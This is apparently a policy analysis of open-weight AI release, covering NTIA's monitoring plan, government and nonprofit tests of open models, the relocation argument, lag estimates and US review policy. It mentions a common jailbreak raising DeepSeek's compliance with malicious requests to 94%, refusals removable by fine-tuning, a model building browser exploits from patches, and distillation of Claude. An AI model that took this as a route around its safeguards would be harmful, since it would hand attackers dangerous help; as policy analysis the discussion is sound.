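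ABC News reported that Anthropic's systems blocked a user who wanted Claude's help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic accepted that such work could also lead to better vaccines, and the case does not establish that the user intended harm. The safeguard stopped Claude from helping with potentially dangerous work, but a user refused in this way can still try an open-weight model.

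### Tests of open-weight models

By 2026, some capable open-weight models would answer such requests. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lack of refusals matters less than the capability, since a determined user could have removed refusals by fine-tuning. But it also lets less skilled users get answers without fine-tuning the model.

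In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organization SecureBio reports a similar contrast across many models. It measured which biological requests each model refused and found the strongest safeguards in a few highly capable closed models. It argued that these safeguards offer little practical security if people can get the same help from permissive open-weight models. This supports limits on release, but, as NTIA recognized, only if they come before the first such model is public.

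Developers of new models already make comparisons of this kind. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, Beam's developer rated the model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited" and compared its biological abilities with those of twelve open models, including GLM-5.2. This comparison fits the third condition of NTIA's test and has the same weakness, because the baseline rises with each release.

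On three of the biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam's developer counted every answer that did not match the reference as wrong and did not report refusals separately. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to share it. The two may be similarly reassuring in a closed model, but refusals are less reassuring in an open-weight model because fine-tuning can remove them. The developer did distinguish refusals from lack of knowledge on another test, which better indicates what a modified copy could do.

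Governments have published more about cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, and found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the institute calls the danger from such models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but also recognizes their benefits for privacy, cost and independence from a provider. The institute also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks without human direction, which is closer to a real operation than solving isolated problems.

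In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched on July 16 and whose weights it planned to publish by July 27. Their preliminary assessment found the model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* reported on July 24 that its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026). Officials had thus tested a model before its planned open release, as both MIRI and NTIA wanted. But Moonshot is outside American and British jurisdiction, so neither government would have had the power to stop the release even if the model had proved more dangerous.

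## Would restrictions move development abroad or out of view?

NTIA wrote that restrictions on model weights "could force investment and talent to relocate to more permissive jurisdictions". It gave no estimate of how much would move, and the sentence has no endnote. The three notes just before it support other claims, none of them about companies or researchers moving between countries. One cites the National Association of Manufacturers on why outsiders can examine a model more easily when they have its weights. The other two cite comments on research, including an example in which researchers used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

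Castro (2024), director of the Center for Data Innovation, made the claim more directly in the think tank's comment to NTIA. He wrote that American firms interested in open AI "would likely consider relocating abroad", and that China and other countries would take their place. He named no firm that had considered moving and cited no study, but he offered a precedent, the US controls on exporting encryption in the 1990s.

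### The encryption precedent

In 1991, when American companies could not freely export strong encryption, the programmer Phil Zimmermann created Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an open-source program for encrypting and signing files and messages. Its keys were at least 128 bits long, which made it much stronger than the export rules allowed. After Zimmermann published it, the government investigated him for breaking those rules but eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to see the controls as impractical because they did not keep encryption from criminals, and as counterproductive because they stopped American businesses from building strong encryption into their products.

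Castro was arguing against restrictions on AI, and his account is one-sided. American companies that obeyed the controls sold weaker versions of their software abroad for years. Some work also moved abroad. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia to sell encryption developed outside the reach of the US rules, though it kept its headquarters in the United States. In the same year, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, but many of the suppliers might have entered the market even without the controls. The US government relaxed the rules substantially in January 2000.

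A leading AI model is much harder to produce than PGP, which one programmer could write and an ordinary computer could run. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years. Training also takes large numbers of specialized chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The US government could use export controls to make it difficult for a developer that left the country to get chips elsewhere, though individual researchers could leave more easily.

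Once a model is public, the comparison with PGP is much closer, because the weights are easy to copy and nobody can recall them. The precedent is therefore good evidence against trying to withdraw published models, but weaker evidence against restricting future models that only a few companies can afford to train.

An NTIA endnote cites a comment that AI companies might rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to the encryption rules, to argue that export restrictions on weights violate the First Amendment. NTIA expected fewer legal problems for a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, than for one based on expression. It was still unclear in October 2026 whether weights are speech, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

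### Where open-weight models come from now

Foreign developers have become the main source of leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases by date. Meta made four of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek made two each. Chinese developers made nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

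The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

All this happened without a US ban on publishing weights. American companies were free to publish their strongest models and mostly chose not to. These events are therefore not evidence that restrictions cause relocation, but they do support one step of the relocation argument, that other countries can supply good models if American ones are missing.

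Chinese companies had their own reasons to release model weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) suggested in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights was practical for Moonshot because other organizations could then run the model on their own machines. If that is right, a shortage of computing power encourages open release in China whatever the United States does about its own models.

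It is harder to tell how much Chinese developers still depend on American models. In 2024 Withers noted that leading Chinese laboratories had trained models using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama. He suggested letting American models spread if they were as capable as Chinese ones or slightly better, while discouraging the release of the most advanced. By that standard, publishing Ergo gave Chinese developers little help, since a better Chinese model was already public.

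Chinese developers may still be learning from closed American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic alleged that others had sent Claude huge numbers of requests to extract its reasoning and abilities. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent it, because it requires only the access that paying customers have.

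The relocation argument also assumes that other countries will stay permissive, and China may become less so. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It also provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. Existing Chinese models would thus remain available, but a future one might need a license before its first release. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

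To test the relocation argument properly, researchers would need a restriction and a record of what happened after it. The closest case so far involves closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Later versions of Fable have been available to the public.

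Data on where Anthropic's foreign customers went, and whether they came back, would be good evidence on whether users switch to foreign suppliers. The rush to subscribe to Kimi K3 five weeks later is not enough to show this, because a strong new model would have attracted customers anyway. To study talent and investment, researchers could compare where restricted developers and similar unrestricted ones hired staff and bought computing power before and after the restriction.

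### Seeing the model and seeing its use

The visibility argument is about who can examine a model, which is separate from who can see how people use it. Use is easier to monitor with closed models, because the company that runs one can watch for misuse.

The research group Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the patches to identify the flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues reported. Outsiders could discover this ability and warn people about it, but a criminal could also run the model privately to attack Firefox users, and the developer would have no record of it.

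A restriction would make models harder to examine, but it could make their use easier to monitor if users moved to closed services. If they downloaded a Chinese model instead, American companies and officials would be no better able to monitor what they were doing.

The claim that restrictions would push sharing into unmoderated channels has less support. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent when no rule prevented an ordinary release, so that case is not an example. The leak of Meta's first Llama model is more relevant, because Meta had tried to allow only researchers access. MIRI cited a similar incident at Mistral, in which someone anonymously posted a link to the company's weights on the message board 4chan.

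MIRI argued that weights are safer when they are stored in fewer places, each with better security. This suggests that a rule letting many approved researchers download a model would risk leaks like Llama's. Leaks would be less likely if researchers used the model on the developer's servers, but the researchers would have less freedom to experiment.

Researchers could gather better evidence on both points. If a hosting site removed a popular model, they could measure how many people then shared it by torrent. They could also give one team of testers the full weights and another team controlled access to the same model, and compare the flaws each team found.

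### How much time governments have

NTIA's plan to watch closed models and act before open ones catch up depends on the lag between the two, called the policymaking runway. In 2024 MIRI estimated the lag at about two years from a single comparison, in which Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, seemed to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from March 2022. The calculation, which MIRI called naive, implied that open-weight models would match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026.

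They did so more than a year sooner. According to the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. Claude 3 Opus was new when MIRI wrote its comment, so the lag was under ten months.

Withers, writing for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expected the lag to grow. Training was becoming more expensive, good training data was running short, and companies were publishing less about their methods. The leading companies had also started to sell cheap, fast versions of their models, and low price and speed had been strengths of open models. Mistral, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models, had just kept those of Mistral Large private. The lag in general ability has not grown to anything like two years, though Withers had reasonable grounds for the forecast.

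Current estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones still differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model to reach the same score.

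| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, March 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B with GPT-3.5 | About 2 years |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
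| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A single release can change the figure greatly. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind, but DeepSeek-R1, released the next month, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The figure also depends on the test. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the lead on another index. When it launched in October 2026, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

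The cybersecurity figure is more useful for policy than an average across all abilities, because a government would restrict a model for a particular danger. Six or seven months is still short, given that NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report.

Governments can gain some time by testing closed models before the public gets them. Raschka measured the lag starting from public release, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An official who saw such a model in testing would have longer to prepare than the measured lag.

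The US government can also act much faster than NTIA did. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was public by about June 9, 2026, so the Commerce Department issued its directive within days. The directive worked because Anthropic controlled the servers and could switch the model off. Moonshot can't do the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4. The model had been available through Moonshot's interface since October 23, so outside testers had 12 days to examine it before the weights were published. In that time a government could warn software companies to fix flaws more quickly, but the United States had no direct authority to stop the release.

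### What became of NTIA's plan

Less than six months after NTIA published its report, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for it, but some of the testing NTIA recommended continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, left decisions about release to developers and called for a supportive environment for open models. It also asked CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks.

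CAISI has since tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This test and the later assessment of Kimi K3 produced the kind of evidence NTIA wanted the government to collect.

NTIA wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before their weights became public, and to publish the results as far as possible. Testing of American models has developed differently. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House gave companies a framework for these tests that excludes American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The framework covers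 closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, which companies submit voluntarily. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

This choice has some logic, since NTIA saw tests of closed models as a warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. But testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it afterward. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. By then the weights of the model that prompted the change could already be public.

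The US government has not made open-weight AI a formal priority either. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that it is missing from the 15 critical technologies the White House listed in August. By mid-October, the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor responded to the distillation allegations by putting their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organizations. Zhou described a narrower response that combined bans on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American competitors.

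American companies could still publish weights at the end of 2026. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, and the August framework, as reported, would not have required the company to offer the model for testing first.
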